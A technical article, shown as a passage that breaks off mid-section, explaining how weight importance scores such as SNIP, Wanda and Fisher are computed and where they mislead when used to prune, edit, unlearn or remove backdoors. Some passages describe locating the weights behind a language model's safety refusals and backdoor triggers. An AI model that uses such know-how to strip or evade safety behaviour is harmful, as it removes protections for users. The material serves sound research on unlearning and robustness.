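# Parameter importance scores in pruning, editing, unlearning and backdoor removal, and where they mislead

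## Background: scoring weights in order to remove a behavior

A parameter importance score estimates how much some behavior of a neural network depends on one of its weights or neurons. Engineers devised such scores to make networks smaller by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. Researchers now use the same or similar scores to remove unwanted behaviors, such as reciting a private phone number. They change the weights that score highest for the behavior, in the hope of removing it and leaving everything else intact. Whether this works depends on what the score measures and on how networks store what they learn.

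### Weights, neurons and transformer layers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. This difference matters for removal because, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the weights hold what a model has learned, while the activations make it visible. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) instead mostly uses "neuron" to mean a single weight.

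Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats, without assigning any fact or habit to particular weights.

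Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to that list. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main parts of a layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head takes a weighted combination of information from the lists of that token and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the token's own list. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, this is how the nearby words "water" and "mud" make "bank" mean a riverbank. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block) works on each position separately. Its first weight matrix compares the list with one pattern per neuron. Its second matrix holds one output vector per neuron and adds it to the list, scaled by that neuron's activation. Each MLP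 neuron therefore has a column of incoming weights and a row of outgoing weights, and deleting the neuron means setting these to zero.

A method can score weights, MLP neurons or attention heads, and this choice greatly affects the size of the search. One of the small models in Mishra (2026), *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, has about 1.5 billion weights, 250,880 MLP neurons and 336 attention heads.

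### The recipe in five steps

Methods with quite different aims follow much the same procedure. Suppose a language model gives out a private person's phone number and its developer wants to stop this.

1. Choose examples of the behavior. Here they are questions about the person, together with answers that contain the number. The examples on which one computes a score are the calibration data. In unlearning research the examples to remove form the forget set, and a retain set holds examples on which the model should stay as it was. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, define both as sets of prompts paired with outputs.

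2. Score the weights on these examples. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) the score is the size of the weight times its gradient on the forget set, so a weight scores high if it is large and the loss reacts to it. A neuron's score is the average over its highest-scoring weights.

3. Compare with scores on other examples. Weights that help the model to write English at all will score high on the phone number too, because the answer is in English. A ratio or a difference between the two sets of scores serves to filter them out. Some methods skip this step.

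4. Select the top fraction. In *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) the researchers took Wanda, a score from the pruning literature, computed it on the forget data and kept the top 10 percent. A cutoff of this kind always returns a set of weights of the requested size, whether or not the behavior sits in a small set.

5. Zero, shrink, freeze or retrain that fraction. Zeroing deletes the selected weights and shrinking weakens them. Retraining lets further training change them while everything else stays fixed. Freezing does the opposite, and suits a behavior that the developer wants to protect, such as the refusal of dangerous requests.

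*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) applies all five steps to image models. For each group of weights, it divides the size of the gradients on the data to forget by the size of the gradients on the remaining data, then shrinks the groups with a high ratio. Next it deletes groups until the network reaches a target size, preferring those that matter little to the network in general but a lot to the data to forget. Finally, it retrains the remaining network to do badly on the data to forget and well on the rest. This retraining is itself a standard unlearning method, so a good final result alone does not prove that the weights were well chosen.

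The paper explicitly states the premise that pruning should remove essentially those weights most responsible for encoding the unwanted information. Much work of this kind rests on the same premise, often without stating it.

Four fields apply the recipe to different ends:

- Pruning makes a network smaller and cheaper to run, and calls for a score that finds the weights the network can do without.
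- Model editing changes a single fact, such as who holds an office, and calls for a place where a small update alters that fact and leaves its neighbors alone.
- Unlearning aims at a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set, and calls for the weights that carry the influence of those examples.
- Backdoor removal is directed at a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in an image, is in the input, and calls for the weights that respond to the trigger, often when the defender does not know what the trigger is.

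The techniques overlap considerably. Localization methods are used to identify the parts of a network responsible for a behavior. Those listed in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) include one that finds and edits the neurons behind private data and another that suppresses or amplifies neurons to change what a model states as fact.

### Four meanings of "important"

The word "important" covers at least four properties of a weight, and papers often slide from one to another.

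One is the deletion effect, the immediate change in behavior from removing the weight. Mishra defines importance in this sense, as the rise in the loss when one removes, or ablates, a component. Researchers can ablate a component by setting its output to zero or, as Mishra does, by replacing it with its average over the calibration data, and the two methods may give different results. The effect also depends on the rest of the network, which may compensate for the removed part.

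Another is sensitivity, or how much the behavior reacts to small changes in the weight. The gradient measures this, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every weight, while ablation takes a separate run for each part. Ferrando and colleagues draw the same contrast for the words of an input, where a gradient captures how sensitive the prediction is to a word and removing the word tests how much influence it had. The two measures can disagree. Suppose one weight pushes the probability of the right digit up to 99.99 percent. A small change in the weight hardly moves that probability, so the gradient is close to zero, yet deleting the weight may end the behavior. Conversely, deleting a weight whose value is already zero changes nothing, though the behavior may respond strongly to a small change in it.

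A weight can also be important as a storage location, meaning that training wrote the behavior there. This is a claim about the network's history, and neither of the other two measures establishes it. If the model needs a weight to produce any digits, deleting that weight stops the model from reciting the phone number, even if the weight reached its present value long before the model saw the number. Conversely, if training stored the number in two places, deleting only one does nothing. In an ordinary model, nobody knows where training stored a given fact. Boglioni and colleagues point out that a second score cannot reveal the location, because two scores can agree and both be wrong. They therefore choose in advance which weights may change while the model learns a fact.

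Finally, a weight may belong to the set that is best to change in order to remove the behavior. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that which weights store a piece of information is a descriptive question, while the choice of which weights to update depends on outcomes. They define the value of a set of weights as how much the model forgets minus how much else it loses when a given unlearning procedure changes only that set. This value depends on the procedure as well as the weights, so a set that works well with one procedure may work badly with another. Testing every set would take far too much computation, so a score that is quick to compute is an attractive substitute.

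The reverse inference, that a behavior is stored wherever intervening on it works well, is no safer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) argues that a successful edit at some location is not evidence that the behavior resides there. Similarly, cutting a radio's power cable stops the music even though the music isn't stored in the cable.

Most scores measure sensitivity or approximate the effect of deleting a weight. Researchers usually then infer that a high-scoring weight stores the behavior, and take that as a reason to intervene on it. Each of these steps can fail, and how often depends largely on how the network stores the behavior.

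### Distributed, redundant, superposed and entangled storage

Storage is distributed when many weights each contribute a little to a behavior, so that removing any one of them has little effect but removing them all eliminates the behavior. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others on concepts that spread over many units. Distributed storage is difficult for scoring methods because each weight's score is small, perhaps too small to tell from noise, and the top-scoring fraction contains only some of the weights that carry the behavior. Mishra, for example, could rank neurons reproducibly only in groups of about a hundred.

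Storage is redundant when several parts carry the behavior and any one of them can produce it if another is gone. Ablating the parts one at a time can therefore make each look unimportant, because the others make up for its loss. If the parts are deleted cumulatively, the first deletion may have no effect and the last may remove the behavior entirely. Distributed storage differs in that each deletion removes a small piece of the behavior, and these losses can add up.

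A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a phone number". Many researchers think of a feature as a direction, that is, a particular pattern of activation across the neurons of a layer. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, so damage to one neuron affects every feature that uses it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks adopt this arrangement when each feature is seldom active. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature has the same effect on the rest of the network as slight activity in others. Superposition is also one explanation for the many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A score for such a neuron may accurately measure its part in the unwanted behavior without indicating that removing it would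 damage other features.

A behavior to be removed is entangled with one to be kept when the two share structure in the model, so that removing the first can damage the second. Superposition can entangle unrelated behaviors. Related behaviors can also be entangled because they use the same machinery. For example, a model that recites one person's phone number probably uses the same machinery to link other names to other numbers. Entanglement depends on what the developer wants to remove. The weights behind all phone numbers are entangled if the developer wants to remove one number and keep the rest, but much less so if all of them are to be removed. Comparing scores on the forget set with scores on other data can reveal entanglement, provided that the other data include the behavior at risk. The comparison cannot undo the entanglement, because if the same weights carry both behaviors, selecting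 whole weights cannot separate them.

A behavior can have several of these properties at once. For example, a model may store two copies of a fact, each spread over thousands of weights that are also used for other facts.

To justify an intervention, a score should at least beat a random baseline, in which the same intervention is applied to an equal number of randomly chosen weights. If intervening on the top-scoring weights removes no more of the behavior than this baseline, or damages the retain set as much, the score has contributed nothing. A harder test is relearning, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training, often on other data. If a phone number comes back after training on text that does not contain it, the intervention had only hidden the number, whatever the scores were.

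## How magnitude, gradient, Fisher and activation scores are computed

Measuring how much deleting each weight raises the loss takes a separate run per weight, so researchers estimate the rise from quantities they can compute for all weights at once. Most of the common scores are versions of the same estimate with different terms left out.

### The second-order expansion

Write θ for the list of all weights, L for the average loss on the calibration data and δ for a change in the weights. A Taylor expansion predicts the change in the loss from its slope and curvature at the current weights:

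ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. The diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature along weight i, or how fast the slope for that weight changes as the weight itself moves. An off-diagonal entry H_ij tells how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves, and so records an interaction between the two. Deleting weight i means setting δ_i = −θ_i and leaving every other entry of δ at zero, which gives

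ΔL ≈ −θ_i g_i + ½ H_ii θ_i²

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) keeps only the curvature term, ½ H_ii θ_i², under three assumptions. The "extremal" assumption is that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where g is zero. The "quadratic" assumption is that higher-order terms are negligible. The "diagonal" assumption is that deleting several weights increases the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone, so the off-diagonal entries of H can be ignored. Those entries don't affect the estimate for a single deletion, but deleting a thousand weights from one ranking relies on the assumption. A backward pass computes all the H_ii and takes about as much compute as the one for the gradient.

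In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights, the summed scores predicted the actual rise in the loss well until about 800 weights (roughly 30 percent) had been removed. Beyond that, they underestimated it. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to the higher-order terms and interactions between weights that the scores leave out.

If the curvature is the same for every weight, the score ranks weights in the same order as their magnitude, |θ_i|, because it depends only on θ_i². Magnitude is computed without calibration data, so it cannot identify which weights matter for a particular piece of knowledge, such as a phone number or French grammar.

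Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the diagonal assumption and kept the other two. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes weight i and lets all the other weights move to make up for it. The problem is to minimize ½ δᵀHδ subject to δ_i = −θ_i. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, and e_i for the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, the solution takes three steps:

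1. Setting the derivative to zero gives Hδ + λe_i = 0, so δ = −λH⁻¹e_i.
2. The constraint fixes the multiplier at λ = θ_i / [H⁻¹]_ii.
3. Substituting both into ½ δᵀHδ gives the score, θ_i² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii).

When H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_ii equals 1/H_ii and the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise, the two scores can differ a lot. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has curvature 1, and the off-diagonal entry between them is 0.9. Each weight's Optimal Brain Damage score is 0.5, but its Optimal Brain Surgeon score is only 0.095, because when one weight is deleted, the other can rise to 1.9 and offset most of the increase in loss.

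Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they tried. In a nine-weight network trained on XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. The network could still solve XOR after the Optimal Brain Surgeon deletion, but not after either of the other two, even with retraining.

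The Optimal Brain Surgeon score is the increase in loss from deleting a weight after the remaining weights have been adjusted to compensate. That suits an engineer who wants to preserve the behavior. For a developer who wants to remove a behavior and leaves the other weights unchanged, the uncompensated score ½ H_ii θ_i² is closer to the actual effect. The full Hessian is far too large to compute for a modern model, with about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries for 1.5 billion weights, so later methods compute it in blocks or replace it.

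### Keeping the slope: SNIP

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) keeps the first-order term of the expansion instead. It prunes networks before training, when the loss is far from a minimum and the gradient is not zero. Each weight is multiplied by a switch c_i, which is 1 to keep the weight and 0 to delete it. Testing every switch would again take one run per weight, so SNIP lets c_i take values in between and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to c_i at c_i = 1. By the chain rule, which *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out, the absolute value of this derivative is |θ_i g_i|. SNIP then divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which doesn't change their order.

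SNIP ignores curvature by assuming that the loss changes linearly as a connection is scaled from full strength to zero. It also discards the sign of the change, so a weight whose deletion would lower the loss scores as high as one whose deletion would raise it by the same amount. Lee and colleagues did this on purpose, because before training they wanted to keep every connection with a large effect in either direction.

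Another difficulty is that a fully trained network's average gradient over the training data is close to zero, because examples that push a weight up cancel those that push it down. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) look for the weights behind a language model's refusals. They compute |θ_i g_i| separately for each prompt-response pair and then average, so gradients of 3 and −3 on two examples contribute 3|θ_i| each instead of cancelling. The resulting score measures how far the losses on single examples would move in either direction, and no longer approximates the change in the average loss.

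### Wanda and the output of a layer

Wanda, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, uses no gradient. The score of the weight from input j to output i of a layer is

|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where X_j lists the values of input j over all calibration tokens and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Inputs matter because they vary so much in large language models. From roughly six billion weights upward, a few features take values about 100 times larger than usual. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 adds 10 to the neuron's sum, while a weight of 2 on an input of 1 adds only 2, yet magnitude would delete the smaller weight first.

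The score approximates the solution to a problem about one layer. Suppose one has to set a given share of the entries of the weight matrix W to zero and wants the layer's output to change as little as possible. With M as a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the quantity to minimize is

‖WX − (M ⊙ W)X‖²

Deleting W_ij alone changes only output i of the layer, by W_ij X_j, so the squared error is W_ij² ‖X_j‖², which is the square of the Wanda score. If several weights are deleted from the same row, the error also contains products of their inputs, which Wanda ignores. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each output neuron, with the neuron's output in place of the loss. SparseGPT, a slightly earlier pruning method, applies Optimal Brain Surgeon in the same way, but it needs a matrix inverse for each layer, while Wanda needs a single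 forward pass.

Wanda compares weights only within a row, which contains the weights leading into one neuron. Sun and colleagues found that this worked consistently better than comparing weights across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. Wanda scores are therefore not meant for ranking weights in different layers.

A more serious limit for removing behaviors is that the formula doesn't include the behavior's loss. A weight scores high if it changes the layer's output on the calibration text, even if later layers don't use that change. Wei and colleagues narrow the score a little by counting only the response tokens, not the prompt tokens.

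### The true and the empirical Fisher

Fisher scores average squared gradients. They come in two versions, which differ in the labels on which one computes the gradient. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. In a language model y is the next token. The diagonal of the true Fisher matrix is

F_ii = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

so that every possible label counts in proportion to the model's own probability for it. The empirical Fisher uses only the label y_n recorded in the data:

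F̃_ii = (1/N) Σ_n (∂ log p(y_n|x_n) / ∂θ_i)²

For a loss of −log p, a weight's Fisher score is the average of its squared per-example gradients. In the full Fisher matrix, the entry for weights i and j is the average product of their two derivatives. Almost everyone who scores weights keeps only the diagonal, and so makes the same diagonal assumption as Optimal Brain Damage.

The squared gradient can stand in for a second derivative because the two are equal when averaged over labels drawn from the model. The Hessian uses recorded labels, so it matches the true Fisher if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) give a more general condition in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. For the usual losses, the true Fisher is the Hessian minus a term that depends on the prediction errors,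 and this term disappears when the model fits the data perfectly.

Replacing H_ii with F_ii in the Optimal Brain Damage score gives ½ θ_i² F_ii. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) calls the use of this score Fisher pruning. Other methods use F_ii alone, which implicitly assumes that all weights will move by the same distance. On a single example, the Fisher pruning score with the empirical Fisher is ½(θ_i g_i)², half the square of the SNIP score, so the two scores rank weights identically. Over many examples the rankings can differ, because averaging squares gives more influence to the few examples with large gradients.

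### The dispute over the empirical version

Suppose a model answers yes or no, a single weight sets the log-odds of "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. The curvature of the loss and the true Fisher are then both 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, whichever answer is correct. The empirical Fisher uses the squared gradient for the recorded answer, which is 0.01² = 0.0001 for "yes", about a hundred times too small, and 0.99² ≈ 0.98 for "no", about a hundred times too large. Its average over such cases matches the true Fisher only if "yes" is the recorded answer in 99 percent of them.

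Kunstner and colleagues object that the empirical Fisher takes its labels from the data and not from the model, so despite its name it is not a sample estimate of the Fisher. They argue that the common defense, that the two agree near a minimum, holds only if the model can represent the true label probabilities and has seen enough data for its capacity. When a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, every per-example gradient approaches zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally stays above zero. In binary classification both shrink as the model grows more confident, but the empirical Fisher shrinks much faster. On simple regression problems, optimizer steps based on the empirical Fisher could point almost opposite to those based on the true Fisher. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called the empirical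 Fisher considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. Kunstner and colleagues add that drawing one label per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher for the same amount of computation.

Pruning researchers reply that an importance score only has to put weights in the right order. In *WoodFisher*, Singh and Alistarh (2020) compared the Hessian and the empirical Fisher of a small image classifier and found that the two had much the same pattern and differed mainly in scale. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. They also report that the individual gradients of their trained networks did not vanish and that a few hundred examples were enough. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) confirms the finding about the number of examples for its own pruning method.

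This supports using the empirical Fisher with its off-diagonal entries, which Singh and Alistarh keep within blocks. In their tests on a network with about 300,000 weights, diagonal Fisher scores did worse than magnitude once more than 30 percent of the weights were pruned, even when the scores were computed on 16,000 examples. The block version worked well with 1,000 examples.

Li and colleagues supply better evidence for the diagonal. They tested it alongside a substitute that takes little extra compute because it comes from the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps. In two of their settings, only the ranking of the weights by score matters: pruning up to three quarters of an image classifier, and choosing which half of a language model's fine-tuned weights to keep while resetting the rest. Both scores clearly beat the random baseline, but the experiments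 did not include the true Fisher.

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, did compare the versions directly. The setting is elastic weight consolidation, a method that lets a network learn new tasks without losing old ones by penalizing the movement of each weight in proportion to its Fisher score. On a series of five image tasks, average accuracy was 69.5 percent without the penalty, 83.3 with the empirical Fisher, 83.8 with one sampled label per example and 84.9 with the exact true Fisher. The standard errors of the three Fisher results are 0.65 to 0.8 points. So even the disputed version brings most of the benefit, and the exact one adds perhaps a point and a half. On an easier series all versions reached about 99.1 percent. The exact Fisher on only 500 examples scored 84.6, and van de Ven recommends saving computation in this way.

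Popular software libraries take a cruder shortcut by squaring the summed gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, so opposite gradients cancel before squaring. This shortcut did about as well as the ordinary empirical Fisher (83.4 percent) but needed a very different penalty strength. Practice has changed little, and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026), which cites Kunstner and colleagues, still calls the empirical Fisher practical for this purpose.

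The ranking defense works if the empirical Fisher is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but the factor depends on how confident the model is on each example, which matters for removing behaviors. Suppose the model gets two yes-or-no examples right, one with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.6. One weight affects only the first answer and another affects only the second, and changing the first weight moves the log-odds ten times as much as changing the second by the same amount. The true Fisher sums are 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99 for the first weight and 0.24 for the second. The empirical sums are 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 and 0.16, so the order flips. A thoroughly memorized phone number is also a confident answer, so the empirical Fisher will tend to underrate the weights behind it when the forget set also contains half-learned examples.

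### Three weights, one example

The scores can disagree completely even in a simple numerical example with three weights, A, B and C, in different layers and a single token as the calibration data.

| | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, θ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Norm of its input, ‖X‖ | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Gradient, g | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3 | |
| Magnitude, \|θ\| | **2** | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
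| Wanda, \|θ\|·‖X‖ | 0.2 | **1.0** | 0.4 | B |
| SNIP, \|θg\| | 0.1 | 0.01 | **0.3** | C |
| Empirical Fisher, g² | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | **9** | C |

On one token, the gradient of a weight is its input multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. Dividing the gradients by the inputs gives slopes of 0.5 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.75 for C. Weight B changes its neuron's output the most, so Wanda ranks it first, but the loss hardly depends on that output. Multiplying each Wanda score by its slope gives the SNIP score.

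All weights in a row feed the same neuron and share the same slope, so Wanda and SNIP would rank them identically on a single token. The rankings differ here because they compare weights from different neurons, which Wanda's own procedure does not do.

The four rows don't establish which deletion would change the loss most. SNIP multiplies A's slope by 2, the distance A would move if deleted. That is twenty times as far as C would move, and over such a distance curvature, which the gradient doesn't measure, can change the loss more than the slope does. If H_ii were 1 for weight A, the curvature term would be ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, far above any of the SNIP scores.

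### Other movements and other targets

Two 2026 methods alter the first-order product. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, start from the remark that a predicted effect is always a slope times a movement. Scoring by |g_i| assumes that all weights move equally far, and scoring by |θ_i g_i| assumes that each moves in proportion to its size. Their Expected Safety Impact replaces the movement with σ(θ_i), the standard deviation of the weight, as an estimate of how far fine-tuning might shift it. It also replaces the loss with S, the expected safety of the model's responses to harmful prompts:

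|σ(θ_i) · ∂S/∂θ_i|

S depends on whatever the model writes, whereas the loss on a recorded refusal depends on the probability of that exact wording. Computing the gradient of S starts with the model's answers to harmful prompts, and a separate judge model gives the probability that each answer is safe. Choosing a token is not differentiable, so a smooth mixture of tokens replaces each chosen one. A conversion table then matches the model's vocabulary to the judge's, so that the gradient can pass from the judge back into the model.

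A single copy of a model has only one value per weight, so the standard deviation σ has to be computed over a group of weights. If the group is a whole matrix, σ is the same for every weight in it, and the score ranks those weights in the same order as the gradient alone. σ is a reasonable guess at how far fine-tuning or added noise will move a weight, but deletion moves a weight by exactly θ_i, so the SNIP product, which multiplies the gradient by θ_i, uses the right distance for deletion.

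In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) use −θ_i g_i, the SNIP product with its sign kept. They show that this score is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to log |θ_i|, so it measures sensitivity to percentage changes in a weight. For small ε, scaling the weight by 1 + ε changes the loss by about −ε times the score. Deletion corresponds to ε = −1, which is not small, and the formula then gives the slope term of the original expansion.

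The sign of the score can matter. The weights and gradients in the table are all positive, so the signed scores are −0.1, −0.01 and −0.3. To first order, deleting C would lower the loss on the example. If the example is the phone number to be removed, SNIP ranks C first for deletion even though, by this estimate, deleting it would make the number more likely.

### Combining scores from two datasets

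Methods that filter out generally useful weights with a second score, computed on other data, combine the two scores in different ways.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, select a weight if its Fisher score on the forget set is more than α times its score on the full training data, where the user chooses α. They use the full data instead of the retain set so that they can compute that score once and reuse it for every later request. This makes little difference when the forget set is a small part of the full data, as it usually is.

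Another option is to subtract a multiple of the retain-set score from the forget-set score. This favors weights with a large absolute effect, whereas a ratio can rank a weight highly even if it matters little for anything. Suppose weight P scores 10 on the forget set and 8 on the retain set, Q scores 5 and 1, and R scores 0.02 and 0.001. The ratios are 1.25, 5 and 20, so R ranks first, though deleting it would probably change nothing. With a multiple of 1, the differences are 2, 4 and 0.019, so Q ranks first. However, differences depend on the overall scale of the two sets of scores. If the model is much more confident on one dataset, its gradients there are smaller throughout, and the multiple has to correct for that.

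Taking a ratio of two scores also cancels any factor they share. In a ratio of SNIP scores, the weight's magnitude cancels, leaving a ratio of gradient magnitudes. It also cancels in a ratio of Wanda scores, leaving the norm of input j on the forget set divided by its norm on the retain set. This value is the same for every weight that multiplies input j, so a Wanda ratio can distinguish between a layer's inputs but not between the weights that connect one input to different neurons.

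Wei and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by comparing ranks. They list the top q percent of weights in each row on a safety dataset, where the model refuses harmful requests, and the top p percent on a dataset of ordinary instructions. The weights on the first list but not the second are their candidates for weights that serve only safety. The size of a score doesn't matter once a weight is on a list, but the result depends heavily on the two cutoffs. With P, Q and R, removing the top retain-set weight from the top two forget-set weights leaves Q, but removing the top two retain-set weights leaves nothing. Wei and colleagues tried values of p and q from 0.1 to 90 percent.

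## Pruning: from dispensable weights to responsible ones

Pruning deletes the weights with the lowest importance scores. It works if deleting all of them together does little harm to the model. In large language models, the better scores meet this condition for up to about half of the weights. Researchers who want to remove a behavior use the same scores but delete the highest-scoring weights, and good pruning results are weak evidence that this will work.

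### How far the scores work

Pruning researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 6 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, pruned Llama models in one shot, meaning without retraining. They calibrated on 128 passages of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on other text from the same collection.

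| Model | Unpruned | Share deleted | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 50% | 14.89 | 6.31 | 6.09 |
| | | 65% | 37,000 | 18.81 | 10.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 50% | 150.9 | 8.76 | 7.80 |
| | | 65% | 34,000 | 36.48 | 14.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 | 50% | 17.91 | 5.29 | 4.94 |
| | | 65% | 8,300 | 9.83 | 7.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 50% | 40.27 | 2.75 | 2.59 |
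| | | 65% | 11,000 | 5.64 | 4.86 |

Magnitude pruning already does badly at 50 percent sparsity, while Wanda and SparseGPT leave a usable model. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes, so its lead over Wanda does not come only from how it ranks weights.

Removing even 50 percent of the weights does harm, and perplexity doesn't capture all of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 percent, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.3 percent to 49.7 percent after Wanda deleted half its weights, and to 26.8 percent when it deleted 65 percent. The losses are also uneven. The 70B model, with half its weights removed, lost 7 points on math questions but only 3 on a test of resolving pronouns. The deleted weights are therefore dispensable only for the calibration text and whatever resembles it.

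Beyond this range, one-shot pruning breaks down. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that when Wanda deletes 70, 80 and 90 percent of the weights in Llama 2 7B, perplexity is 77, 2,226 and 6,477. With SparseGPT, it is 28, 119 and 1,369 at the same levels. A common explanation is that pruning by these scores aims to preserve each layer's output separately, so small errors accumulate through the network.

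The paper's own method deletes weights in 32 stages. Between stages, it trains a small number of adjustments and then scores the remaining weights again by magnitude times average absolute gradient. With 90 percent of the weights deleted, perplexity is 21. Part of the gain comes from the training, but gradual deletion still beat deleting in a single stage with the same training budget. Whether a weight is dispensable depends on which others have already been deleted, so a ranking computed on the full network becomes less accurate as pruning proceeds. Even with gradual deletion, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.2 percent to 38.8 percent.

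### What removal needs

If an engineer deletes the lower-ranked half of a model's weights and the model still works, the upper half is sufficient for whatever the engineer tested. This doesn't test the order within the upper half, because reversing that order would give the same pruned network. Someone who wants to remove a behavior might delete the top 1 percent of weights, but pruning at 50 percent doesn't test whether the ranking correctly separates those weights from the next 49 percent.

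Different rankings can also prune almost equally well. For the weights leading into the MLP neurons, Kong and colleagues replaced the input size in Wanda's score with a measure of how much the inputs differ from one another. On Llama 2 7B, this lowered perplexity only from 6.31 to 6.25 at 50 percent sparsity, but from 18.8 to 14.6 at 65 percent.

For a removal to succeed, the selected weights must have three properties that pruning does not test:

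- They must be necessary: the behavior weakens when they are gone, and by more than under the random baseline.
- They must be complete: nothing else in the network can carry the behavior once they are gone. Reworded prompts and relearning test this.
- They must be specific: they do little else. Testing this means measuring other abilities, above all those closest to the one removed.

A score can be excellent for pruning and still fail on necessity, completeness and specificity. Suppose a model stores one copy of a phone number in weight A and another in weight B. Either copy is enough, but the model needs weight C to write any digit. A score that ranks A, B and C above thousands of weights that hardly matter is ideal for pruning. But A alone is neither necessary nor complete, because B holds a copy, and C is not specific, because every digit depends on it. Pruning doesn't expose these problems,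 because it keeps all three weights.

Mistakes also do more harm when high-scoring weights are removed to eliminate a behavior than when low-scoring ones are pruned. Pruning that leaves ten thousand useless weights in place wastes a little memory. A removal that wrongly includes ten thousand weights may take out some that another ability depends on, and if it misses one copy of the mechanism behind the behavior, the behavior survives. Duplicates help with pruning, since one of them can be removed without losing the ability.

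Some selections do well on part of this test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Removing one head cut accuracy from 78.5 percent to 50.4 percent and left general performance unchanged. Removing five cut accuracy to 30.1 percent and lowered scores elsewhere by about one point. These results are good evidence that the heads are necessary and fairly specific. The set is not complete, because the model still solved almost a third of the problems without it.

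### Shuffling which weights stay

More fundamentally, a score may not identify particular weights at all. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined three methods for image classifiers. SNIP and GraSP score the weights before training, and GraSP is designed to keep the pruned network's gradient large. The third, the lottery ticket method, trains the full network, keeps the weights that ended up largest, resets them to their starting values and trains again.

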